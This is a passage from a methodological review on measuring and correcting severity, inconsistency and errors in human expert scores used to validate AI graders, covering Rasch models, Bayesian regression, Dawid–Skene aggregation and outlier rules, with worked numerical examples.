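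Somasekharan and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their annotator scored five cases, and the researchers compared those scores with ones they had already agreed on. Where the scores differed, the researchers reworded the rubric and kept their expected scores. This is reasonable for their benchmark because they had planted the gaps and contradictions themselves and knew what a model should have asked about. For an essay or a research plan, the expected scores would just be the researchers' opinion, and the procedure would train the expert to reproduce it. The researchers also acknowledge that a study with one annotator can't measure how well experts agree with each other.

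In the health benchmark, the comparison after each practice round included scores from the AI jury that the clinicians were supposed to validate. The clinicians couldn't see the jury's scores while scoring the main set. But if the guides written after each round moved them toward the way the jury applied the rubric, the reported 79–93% agreement (within one point) is partly a result of the practice rounds and guides. Keeping the AI grader out of calibration would be safer.

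Ariel and Laban have the most convincing evidence that their rubric works when other people apply it. They acknowledge that two people who wrote a rubric together are almost bound to agree, so they recruited two outside scorers, who rated 191 of the 4,134 responses. On the hardest scale, which measures how far reassurance had replaced substance, the outsiders reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with Ariel and Laban. The rule for discussing disagreements is a weakness, because on a scale from 0 to 3, one scorer could be a full point stricter than the other on every response without triggering a discussion.

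### Whether training makes scores better

None of these projects randomly assigned experts to calibration or no calibration, so their results can't show how much calibration helped. Agreement may rise between rounds just because the second batch is easier or the experts are more familiar with the task.

Educational testing shows how close trained scorers' averages can get. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit of AI essay graders, includes four sets of English school essays in which two trained people had independently scored each essay. The average scores of the first and second rater differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, against 28% for the widest gap in the voice-agent study. This doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the tasks and rubrics also differ. The gap would also look small if several people took turns as first and second rater, because their differences would average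 out. Experts can also still disagree a lot after training, as they did in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*.

A deeper objection is that discussion may produce conformity instead of accuracy. People tend to defer to a senior or confident colleague, which raises agreement whether or not that colleague is right. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes the related point that raters can agree closely on a biased assessment.

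Conformity would also make double scoring less useful. If two experts each misjudge 10% of pass-or-fail answers and their errors are independent, about 1% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they adopt each other's habits until they make the same mistakes, every agreement statistic improves, but 10% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

Many scoring disputes are about conventions, and on these a benchmark needs experts to conform. For example, experts may disagree about whether to deduct two points or three for a missing justification, but neither is correct until someone sets a rule. In PatientAgentBench, a conversation that gives the chatbot little to do on some criterion gets a default score of 4 out of 5 on it, a convention clinicians have to be told. Other disputes are about facts, such as whether a step in a proof is false, and the answer doesn't depend on what the group thinks.

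This reply works only if the discussion sticks to conventions. The organisers can help by having experts write down their reasons before they talk, and by recording the rule the discussion produces instead of a vote on the score. They can also include practice answers with planted errors. If agreement rises but the experts find no more of the planted errors than before, they have probably learned to match each other.

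### The choice of scale

The scale affects how well scores match. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items on three scales. Graders could give fractional scores, so the experiment varied the range of the scale but not the number of available scores.

| Scale | ICC, average of twelve people | ICC, people's average against the models' average |
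|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The human figures are almost the same across the three scales, but they describe the average of twelve people's scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of one person's scores is about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100. This difference could matter for most benchmarks, which have one to three experts per answer. The evidence for 0–5 is still modest. It comes from one group of students, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, people and models agreed best on 0–10.

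Experts and the AI grader should also use the same scale. In the voice-agent study, people scored overall fidelity from 1 to 5, while the AI judge had only three levels, which the researchers mapped to 1, 3 and 5. The judge could not give a 2 or a 4, so some of the disagreement was unavoidable.

### Offsets and z-scores

The simplest way to correct for severity after scoring is to subtract from each expert's scores their average difference from the other experts' scores. In the running example, leaving aside the sixth answer for now, C's average is 4.0 and the average of A and B is 3.1. Subtracting C's offset of 0.9 brings C's scores for answers 3 to 5 to within 0.1 points of what A and B gave.

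This method can make scores worse, as it does for the first answer. All three experts gave that answer a 7, the highest possible score, so C had no room to be lenient, but the correction still lowers C's score to 6.1.

A popular alternative is the z-score:

z = (score − expert's average score) / standard deviation of the expert's scores

Z-scoring rescales each expert's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in severity between experts and corrects for those who use only the middle of the scale. To return the scores to the original units, researchers multiply them by the standard deviation of all scores and add the overall average.

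Z-scores put experts on a common scale only if every expert saw equally good answers. If D gives four answers from a weak model scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and E gives four from a strong model scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, both experts get z-scores of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The strong model's answers then look no better than the weak model's, even if D and E are equally strict.

Assigning answers to experts at random reduces the problem, but the average quality of small batches still varies by chance. If the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each expert scores 25 of them, the averages of two equally strict experts will typically differ by about 0.7 points. Converting to z-scores removes that difference as if it came from severity. With 100 answers each, the typical difference is still about 0.35 points. When real differences in severity are smaller than this, z-scores add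 more error than they remove.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A better method estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the experts at the same time. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of an older model for exam results. It describes how likely an expert is to give one score instead of the score just below:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = answer quality − item difficulty − expert severity − threshold of step k

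Every term on the right is in logits, the unit of log odds. The threshold measures how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k, and is the same for every expert. For example, going from 6 to 7 on a proof may be much harder than going from 2 to 3.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the item difficulty is 0 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.2. For an expert of average severity, the log odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.8, so the odds are about 2.2 to 1. For an expert who is stricter by 0.5 logits, the log odds are 0.3 and the odds about 1.35 to 1. Software estimates quality, severity and thresholds by choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. An answer that got a 4 from a strict expert therefore has a higher estimated quality than one that got a 4 from a lenient expert. Researchers can convert the estimate back into points by calculating the expected score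 from an expert of average severity.

The logarithm solves the problem with C's 7. On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, one extra logit of severity lowers the expected score of a middling answer (quality 0) by 0.72 points. It lowers the expected score of an excellent answer (quality 3) by only 0.20 points, because even strict experts usually give excellent answers full marks.

The model comes from exams, where each person answers many questions, so item difficulty can be separated from the student's ability. In a grader benchmark, each answer belongs to one question. If experts give the answer a single overall score, the question's difficulty can't be separated from the answer's quality, so researchers leave the difficulty term out. If experts score several criteria, the criteria can serve as the items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* does this for summaries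 that people and AI models had scored on several dimensions.

Several AI projects use the model on human scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to correct human labels in AI pipelines. *VetScore* (2026), which checks AI answers to questions about animal health, uses it to combine annotators' ratings of how harmful a claim could be. It estimates separate thresholds for each annotator, so it can represent an annotator who is generous with middle scores but reluctant to give the highest one.

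This approach can also avoid the conformity problem. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum* points out that experts don't have to agree with each other for the model to work. A strict expert and a lenient one are expected to give different scores, but each must be consistent. An organiser could therefore keep discussion to a minimum and use the model to remove the differences in severity. The model would not correct a misreading that affects only some answers, so experts still need some training.

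Severity in the model is also relative. The experts' severities are usually set to average zero, so if all of them are two points too lenient, the model will not reveal it. Setting the correct zero point requires anchor items or some other outside standard.

### How much the experts' answers must overlap

The model can compare two experts only if their scores are connected. Suppose again that D and E share no answers. If D's severity and the quality of every answer D scored both increase by one logit, the changes cancel out in the formula and all the predicted scores stay the same. The data therefore can't show whether D is a strict expert who scored good answers or a lenient one who scored poor answers.

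The connection can be indirect. If A and B share some answers and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C through B, but the errors add up. Suppose each expert's scores have a random error of one point. If all three score the same 20 answers, the estimated difference in severity between A and C has a standard error of 0.32 points. If A and B share 20 answers, and B and C share a different 20, the standard error rises to 0.45 points.

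Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take 200 answers scored by both experts, which is more than many grader benchmarks contain. With 20 shared answers, a difference of a quarter of a point is not worth correcting, but C's leniency of nearly a point would be clear enough to correct.

If each expert scores all the answers to a different question, an expert's severity can't be separated from the difficulty of the question. Having each expert score a different AI model's answers is worse, because severity then can't be separated from the quality of the model, and comparing models is often the purpose of the study. Ideally, every expert scores some answers from each question and each model, plus a common set that all experts score.

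The standard model makes further assumptions that real experts may violate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several: an expert's severity is the same for every answer and does not depend on the order of scoring, and all experts are equally consistent. Newer versions of the model relax these assumptions, but each adds quantities to estimate, and with a few hundred scores the estimates quickly become unreliable.

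*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a stricter attitude in the Rasch tradition, which requires the data to fit the model rather than the reverse. An expert who is harsh in the morning and generous in the afternoon has no single severity to correct, but fit statistics can flag such experts. If the estimated thresholds are in the wrong order, experts are probably not using some score level as the rubric intends.

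### Bayesian regression

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a more flexible method. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each score as the visible result of a hidden continuous value:

hidden value = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the AI model that wrote the answer

The regression estimates the effects together with the cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into the available scores. The grader can be a person or an AI model. Adding a term for each pair of grader and graded model shows whether a grader favours particular models, such as those from its own family, which a single severity value would miss.

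The formula has no term for the individual answer, so if one expert happened to get the harder questions, the regression would attribute the lower scores to that expert's severity. Dubois and colleagues' later examples add a term for the question, which helps if several graders have scored answers to the same question.

The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. It also uses partial pooling, which means that estimates for experts with few scores move toward the average of their group. Suppose that experts' severities typically vary by 0.5 points and that the average gap of 0.9 for C comes from five answers, with a random error of one point on each. A simplified version of the calculation gives the observed gap a weight of:

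0.5² / (0.5² + 1² / 5) = 0.56

The estimated leniency is then 0.5 points instead of 0.9. With 50 answers, the weight would be 0.93. The weighting prevents large corrections based on little evidence.

The method can also show how much disagreement comes from severity. Dubois and colleagues remove the estimated grader effects and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. In their example, alpha starts below zero and rises substantially, so most of the disagreement was a steady offset. In the running example, removing C's offset of 0.9 from the first five answers raises alpha from 0.94 to 0.98. It also cuts the average squared gap between experts from 0.80 to 0.26, so about two thirds of the disagreement came from severity. If the adjustment had barely changed alpha, the experts would have needed a clearer rubric instead.

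All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. They show that the calculations work when the assumptions are true, but not how much the calculations improve real expert scores.

### How much a correction can repair: an audit of 12 AI graders

The best measurements of severity correction come from AI graders, since each one can score every answer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because no scores were missing, simple averages were enough to compare the models' severity, and a Rasch model ranked the models in the same order.

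The AI graders' average scores spanned 219 points, from Llama 3.3 70B, which was 30 points more lenient than the human reference, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 189 points stricter. But their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who chose a grader by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity. On the English essays, the spread in severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the AI graders as among the trained human graders.

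The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice exams, with no record of who scored what. The 189 points may therefore partly reflect lenient scoring by those websites. The range of 219 doesn't depend on the human scores, because it only compares the AI graders with each other.

New versions of a grader changed severity as well:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
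|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

These models are no longer current, but the shifts go in both directions even among one company's models, so there is no general correction to apply to the next version. Having both versions score the same 20 anchor essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

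The audit then tested how much anchor essays could help reduce each grader's error. It compared the grader's scores with human scores on the anchor essays, calculated a correction, and applied it to the grader's scores on 400 other essays. It measured error as the root mean square error, a typical error size that gives large errors extra weight.

| Anchor essays | Correction | Average error |
|---|---|---|
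| none | none | 191 |
| 10 | subtract the average offset | 167 |
| 30 | subtract the average offset | 162 |
| 100 | subtract the average offset | 160 |
| 100 | fit a straight line | 154 |
| 100 | match percentiles | 178 |

Calibrating on ten anchor essays achieved more than three quarters of the improvement that 100 did. Even with 100, an error of 160 points remained, partly because subtracting a constant doesn't correct disagreements over particular essays and partly because the human scores are noisy. Matching percentiles, the most flexible method, did worse than subtracting a constant because it fitted the quirks of the anchor essays.

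The gain was larger for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the strict grader Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, still far too many to rely on the grader alone.

On some essay sets, the graders were especially strict with good essays and more lenient with weak ones, which a single offset cannot correct. On another set, the pattern was reversed. Severity also depended on the rubric. Some graders became stricter and others more lenient when asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones. A correction measured on one benchmark may therefore be invalid on another, and the same caution is sensible when human experts move to a new rubric.

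### Finding gross mistakes before correcting severity

A gross mistake in the data can badly distort any of these corrections. In the running example, C's zero on the sixth answer makes a lenient expert look severe.

| | A and B, average | C, average | C appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six answers | 3.58 | 3.33 | 0.25 points severe |
| Without answer 6 | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.90 points lenient |

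A correction based on all six answers would add 0.25 to each of C's scores, which would increase the excess on the first five answers from 0.9 to 1.15 points. Z-scores have the same problem. On the second answer, C's score is one point above A's, and subtracting each expert's average widens the gap to 1.33 points. More advanced models are also vulnerable, because they can account for the zero by estimating a higher severity for C.

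Using the median gap instead of the average protects the estimate of severity. C's median gap from A and B is one point with or without the sixth answer. But the zero stays in the data and still distorts the reference score. Researchers therefore need to look for such scores first, estimate severity without them, and then search again, because a lenient expert's small mistake may show up only after the scores are corrected for leniency.

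## Detecting deviant scores and deviant annotators

Deviant scores and deviant annotators need different checks. Annotator C's zero on the sixth answer is a deviant score, even though C's other scores closely follow A's and B's. A deviant annotator may be unreliable on every answer without ever giving a score that stands out.

### Gap thresholds

The simplest check for individual scores is to have two experts score the same answer and flag it if their scores differ too much. In the running example, a threshold of three points flags only the sixth answer, where C is six points below A and B. A threshold of two points also flags the second answer, which B scored 4 and C scored 6, though nearly half of that gap comes from C's usual leniency.

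Lower thresholds catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms. Suppose two experts each score the same 1,000 answers, the gaps between their scores ordinarily have a standard deviation of one point, and 2% of scores are off by three points because of a slip. About 40 answers then contain a slip.

| Flag if the gap exceeds | Answers with a slip that get a flag | Other answers that get a flag |
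|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 34 of 40 | 44 of 960 |
| 3 points | 20 of 40 | 3 of 960 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms at the lower threshold, while the higher one misses half of the mistakes. A flag doesn't show which of the two experts is wrong, and if both make the same mistake, their scores don't differ and nothing is flagged. An AI model's score can also serve as the second opinion, but the model has its own biases.

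### Residuals

A residual is the difference between a score and the score one would expect from that expert on that answer. Unlike the plain gap between experts' scores, it accounts for how severe or lenient the expert usually is. If expert C is usually a point lenient and gives a 4 to an answer that A and B gave a 6, the gap is two points but the residual is about three, because C would be expected to give about a 7.

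The many-facet Rasch model gives an expected value and a standard deviation for each score. The standardised residual is the observed score minus the expected score, divided by that standard deviation. Thomas Eckes notes in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, a Council of Europe chapter on scoring language exams, that analysts usually treat values above 2 or below −2 as significantly unexpected. About 5% of ordinary scores fall outside that range, so a benchmark with 600 scores would have about 30 flags even if nobody had made a mistake.

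A rough version needs only averages:

expected score = answer's average + expert's average − overall average

For C's zero, the expected score is 4 + 3.33 − 3.5 = 3.83, so the residual is −3.8. But the zero also lowered the answer's average to 4, which gives A's and B's sixes residuals of 1.8 and 2.0, the next largest in the data. Setting aside the score with the largest residual and recalculating is therefore safer. Without the zero, C's expected score for the sixth answer is about 6.9, and A's and B's sixes no longer look odd.

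### What a double-scored sample can repair

Many projects can't afford to have two experts score everything, so they double-score a sample. They can then estimate how many bad scores the whole benchmark contains, but can correct only those in the sample.

Suppose one expert scores each of 1,000 answers and 50 of the scores are badly wrong. A second expert rescores 200 answers chosen at random, and a third decides who is right where they differ. They will find and correct about ten bad scores. About 40 remain, so the error rate has only dropped from 5% to 4%. The sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. With ten errors in 200 answers, the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, so the other 800 answers could contain about 20 to 70 bad scores. Klie and colleagues found that the samples checked in published datasets are often too small for sound conclusions about error rates.

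The sample is more useful if it shows where errors cluster. For example, one expert might have scored a quarter of the answers but made eight of the ten errors. If the sample's proportions hold for the remaining answers, rescoring that expert's other 200 answers would find about 32 of the remaining 40 errors, compared with about ten from rescoring 200 answers at random.

These checks require the double-scored answers to be a representative sample. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), point out that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether such samples are representative. If the double-scored answers all come from the first week, when experts are fresh from training, their error rate probably underestimates the error rate in the remaining answers.

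### Comparing a scorer with the average of the others

To find deviant annotators, researchers often correlate each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores. Leaving the expert out of the average matters a lot in small panels. If two experts agree perfectly and a third enters random numbers with the same spread, the third's scores still correlate at 0.45 with the average of all three, because they make up a third of that average. With 15 scorers, 14 of whom agree perfectly, the correlation is only 0.07.

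| Correlation with the average of the other two | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six answers | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Without answer 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A project that dropped every expert with a correlation below 0.7 would drop C over one bad score, even though C is as consistent as B on the other five answers. Researchers should therefore check whether a low correlation stays low without the expert's most extreme score.

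Correlation does not detect experts who are consistently strict, or who rank answers correctly but score them all near the middle of the scale. Comparing each expert's average and standard deviation with the others' would reveal both problems, provided that the experts scored the same answers.

### Hidden items with known scores

Comparing experts with each other can't detect a mistake that most of them make, but anchor items hidden in the ordinary work can.

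Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, describe how a search engine company monitored the trained judges who rated how relevant web pages were to queries. Only one judge rated each query-page pair, because the company had tens of millions of pairs to rate. To check the judges, the company gave all of them the same hidden pairs and compared their ratings with those of a "super-judge", someone who supposedly knew the guidelines best. It chose difficult pairs, since easy ones don't separate good judges from mediocre ones. One such set had 48 pairs and 148 judges.

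Ten hidden items are too few to judge an expert reliably. Suppose a good expert misjudges 10% of answers and a poor one 30%, and experts fail if they make more than two mistakes in ten. The good expert then fails 7% of the time, but the poor one passes 38% of the time. With 40 hidden items and a limit of seven mistakes, the good expert fails 4% of the time and the poor one passes 6% of the time. But 40 hidden items would be a large part of the work for an expert who scores only 100 answers in total.

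### Deliberately degraded answers

Agreed scores are hard to get for open-ended answers, but it is easy to make an answer worse. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, used this to screen crowdworkers who rated translations on a 100-point slider. Each batch of 100 translations contained:

- 70 outputs of translation systems
- damaged versions of ten of these outputs
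- exact repeats of another ten
- human reference translations for a further ten

When workers rated how well a translation kept the meaning, the damaged version had words deleted, for example four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words. When they rated fluency, two words were duplicated elsewhere in the sentence. At least 40 other translations came between the two in each pair, so workers couldn't easily remember their earlier score.

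The researchers then tested whether a worker's scores dropped more between original and damaged versions than they varied between exact repeats. They used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank, and discarded everything from workers who did not reach p < 0.05. A worker who gives damaged versions lower scores on average can still fail if their scores for identical translations vary just as much. Workers who passed had supplied between 35% and 73% of the batches, depending on the language and the task. The remaining workers' scores ranked the translation systems much as the official evaluation had. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

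Organisers of a grader benchmark could delete the justification of a key step from a proof, or the control group from an experimental plan, and have experts score both the original and the damaged version. They would need to know only that the damaged version deserves a lower score under the rubric, not how much lower. If there are no ties, an expert who scored ten such pairs at random would have only about a 1% chance of rating the damaged version lower in at least nine of them.

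Consistently strict or lenient experts pass this test because their scores drop like everyone else's. Experts who notice a missing paragraph but overlook a subtle false step also pass, unless some of the damage is subtle too. Graham and colleagues don't recommend refusing to pay workers solely because they failed, since some who made an honest effort may fail.

### Infit and outfit

The many-facet Rasch model condenses each scorer's residuals into two fit statistics. Outfit is the average of the squared standardised residuals. Infit weights each squared residual by the variance that the model expects for that score:

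outfit = average of (residual² / expected variance)

infit = sum of residual² / sum of expected variances

Both have an expected value of 1. Values well above 1 mean the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and values well below 1 mean they are suspiciously regular.

Outfit is more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected scores. Suppose an expert gives 19 ordinary scores, each with an expected variance of 1 and a squared residual of 1, and then gives a 5 to an excellent answer. The expected score for that answer was 6.8, with a variance of 0.2 because nearly everyone gives it full marks. The squared standardised residual is 1.8² / 0.2 = 16.2. Across all 20 scores, outfit is 1.76 and infit is 1.16.

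In *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, Linacre (2002) considers infit and outfit mean-square values between 0.5 and 1.5 productive for measurement and warns that one or two observations can push a value above 2. He suggests treating the suspect scores as missing and checking how much the estimates change. This distinguishes a bad score from a bad scorer quite well.

A steadily strict scorer can have excellent fit, as Eckes' analysis of 18 raters of German essays shows:

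| Rater | Severity in logits | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (strictest) | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| 18 | −0.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 07 (most lenient) | −2.24 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Adjusted for essay quality, Rater 16's scores averaged 1.23 points lower than Rater 07's on a four-level scale. Both raters were consistent, so the model can correct for the difference. Raters 15 and 18 were less extreme but also less consistent, and a severity correction cannot fix inconsistency.

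Agreement statistics would have led to very different conclusions about these raters. Raters 13 and 16 had a correlation of 0.84 because they were the two strictest in the group. Raters 01 and 14 gave the same score on only two of 20 essays and had a correlation of 0.21, but their infit values were 0.96 and 1.10. The Council of Europe chapter warns against excluding raters like these for low agreement.

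The limits for acceptable fit are conventions. Several researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3, which would flag Rater 15, whereas Linacre's limits flag nobody. Wright and Linacre (1994), in *Reasonable mean-square fit values*, suggest 0.4 to 1.2 for tests scored by judges who are encouraged to agree, but add that there are no strict rules. According to *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models*, which is about test questions rather than raters, the usual limits don't seem to be based on simulations, and the right limits depend on sample size. Researchers can find limits for their own data by simulating scores from the fitted model many times and measuring how much the fit statistics vary by chance.

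Low infit values are harder to interpret. They can arise when a scorer avoids the ends of the scale, or when paired scorers consult or imitate each other to avoid a penalty for disagreement. But infit is a poor way to detect scorers who favour the middle. Jin and Eckes (2022) found that its results were inconsistent, and misleading when criteria differed a lot in difficulty.

### The BT.500 rule for image and video ratings

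The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes a well-known rule for removing unreliable scorers. It is part of Recommendation BT.500, whose current version is ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). Observers rate the quality of images or video clips, and the analyst then does the following:

1. For each clip, calculate the average score, the standard deviation and the kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme scores.
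2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, treat the scores as normally distributed and draw a band of 2 standard deviations on either side of the average. Otherwise, use √20 standard deviations, or about 4.5.
3. For each observer, count the scores at or above the top of the band (P) and at or below the bottom (Q).
4. Remove the observer if (P + Q) / total scores is above 5% and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is below 30%.

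The second condition in step 4 protects anyone whose unusual scores are mostly on one side. Take two observers who each rated 60 clips:

| Observer | P | Q | Share outside the band | Imbalance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 3 | 3 | 10% | 0% | removed |
| Strict | 0 | 12 | 20% | 100% | kept |

The strict observer stays despite having twice as many unusual scores. Keeping this observer makes sense if the analyst corrects for severity later, but otherwise the strictness remains in the averages. For ratings that observers give continuously while they watch, the ITU has a separate filter that removes observers if more than 20% of their votes fall on the same side of the band.

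The kurtosis step can make the rule miss a score because the score is so extreme. If 14 of 15 observers give a clip a 5 and one gives it a 1, the kurtosis is 13, so the wide band applies. The 1 is 3.6 standard deviations below the average, which is inside that band, so it doesn't count as unusual.

ITU restricts the rule to experiments with relatively few observers, for example fewer than 20, all of whom are non-experts, so a grader benchmark can't cite BT.500 as authority for removing experts. ITU also says to apply the rule only once, which is sensible because removing observers narrows the bands and could make others look deviant.

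The same recommendation includes a newer method that estimates each observer's bias and inconsistency and gives inconsistent observers less weight. A comparison in *ZREC robust recovery of mean and percentile opinion scores* shows that the original rule estimates neither.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Rasch models suit graded scores. For categories such as pass and fail, the standard tool is the Dawid-Skene model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced it to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true responses.

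The model assumes that each answer has a true label and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label to answers with a given true label. Both are unknown, but knowing one would make the other easy to estimate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts from a guess at the true labels, estimates the confusion matrices from it, uses these to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing.

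Suppose experts X, Y and Z label six answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Y | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Z | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Majority | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The majority vote is the first guess, so half the answers are good. Of the three good answers, Y passed two. Adding one to each count, so that no probability is zero, gives Y a rate of (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%. The other rates follow in the same way:

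| | Passes a good answer | Fails a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% |
| Y | 60% | 80% |
| Z | 80% | 40% |

The next step recalculates the probability that each answer is good. On the sixth answer, X and Z said pass and Y said fail:

if good: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128

if bad: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048

The probability that the answer is good is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.048), or 73%. Z's vote has little effect on this probability, because Z passes most bad answers too. For the first two answers, which all three experts passed, the probability is 94%. The second round uses these probabilities instead of the majority vote, and the sixth answer's probability drops to 64%.

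The model can also assign a low probability to the label most annotators chose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2, but the probability of category 1 is only 11%. This is because category 1 is rare, the two annotators who chose it often do so by mistake, and the third rarely misses it. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that a biased annotator can be as informative as a more accurate one, as long as the bias is predictable. Labels from someone who answers without regard to the question have no effect on the estimated probabilities. Low accuracy in the confusion matrix is therefore not enough reason to remove an annotator.

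### How many labels the model needs

In the small example, the added 1s make up two of the five counts behind every percentage, so the results depend heavily on that assumption. Real projects have more data, but often more categories too. A confusion matrix for K categories has K × (K − 1) free values, which is 2 for pass or fail but 56 for a 0–7 scale. An expert who scores 100 answers on that scale sees about 12 at each level, and seven values have to be estimated from those 12 answers.

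Liu and Wang tested how well different methods recover true labels when data are scarce. On simulated labels from three judges, the Dawid–Skene model performed best with 2,000 or more items, but it deteriorated quickly with fewer. A version that pulled all judges' confusion matrices toward a common pattern stayed above 90% accuracy throughout. On the search company's real ratings, the Dawid–Skene model's performance again fell the most when labels were scarce. Simple majority voting came close to the best method, probably because the judges were well trained and usually agreed, as is also likely in a carefully run expert benchmark.

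The model's advantage is clearer when annotators vary in quality and there is more data. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve such annotators labelling 1,500 items, with three labels per item. The model recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. When annotators made different errors on different classes, the model recovered 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. Each annotator supplied about 375 labels on average, far more than most experts give a grader benchmark. The model is rarely used in practice. In the papers they reviewed, Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported combining labels with any probabilistic model.

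Graded scores are also a problem because the model ignores their order and does not assume that 5 is closer to 6 than to 0. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges, notes that the model is misspecified whenever the underlying quality is continuous.

### When most annotators share an error

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If they don't, the model counts a shared mistake as several pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label there, even with the correct error rates for each judge.

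Human experts can produce the same failure. Suppose 20 of 100 proofs omit a routine step, as the rubric allows. X and Y misread the rubric and fail all 20, while Z correctly passes them. All three correctly fail another 30 proofs and pass the other 50. The model will estimate that 50 proofs are bad and that Z wrongly passed 40% of them. More proofs of the same kind would make these estimates more certain. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a hidden item that omits the same step, could show that Z was right.

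### Panels of two or three experts

Most grader benchmarks have too few experts per answer for the usual outlier tests. In a panel of n scorers, no score can lie more than (n − 1) / √n standard deviations from the panel's average. This limit is 1.15 for three scorers and 1.79 for five. A two-standard-deviation rule such as BT.500's therefore cannot flag any score in a panel of five or fewer.

C's zero shows how uninformative such a test is. The scores for the sixth answer are 6, 6 and 0, and the zero is 1.15 standard deviations below the average. A 5 from C would also have been 1.15 standard deviations below, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. The threshold should instead be based on the whole benchmark. If the gaps between experts across 200 answers have a standard deviation of one point, a six-point gap is unmistakable even when an answer has only two scores.

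Tests for deviant experts also have little power when each expert scores few answers. With 20 answers, an expert whose true correlation with the others is 0.7 will have a measured correlation between 0.37 and 0.87 in 95% of cases. For a better expert, with a true correlation of 0.9, the range is 0.76 to 0.96. Because these ranges overlap, a cut-off meant to separate the two kinds of expert will misclassify some of them. If there are only two experts, comparing their scores can't show which one is deviant, because each is equally far from the other. Hidden or degraded items can show this, but only if there are enough of them.

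### When the deviant expert is right

All tests that compare experts with each other treat the majority as the standard. But on hard answers, one careful expert may notice what the others missed. C's zero could be a typing error, or C could have found a fatal flaw in an argument that convinced A and B.

Suppose that 5% of convincing proofs have a hidden fatal flaw, and that each expert independently finds such a flaw 40% of the time and then gives a zero. Suppose also that experts give a sound proof a zero by mistake 1% of the time. The probability that exactly one of three experts gives a zero is then:

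flawed proof: 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.022

sound proof: 0.95 × 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.028

When only one of three experts gives a zero, the zero is right 44% of the time. Automatically favouring the other two scores would be wrong in those cases, and the benchmark would then penalise an AI grader for finding the flaw.

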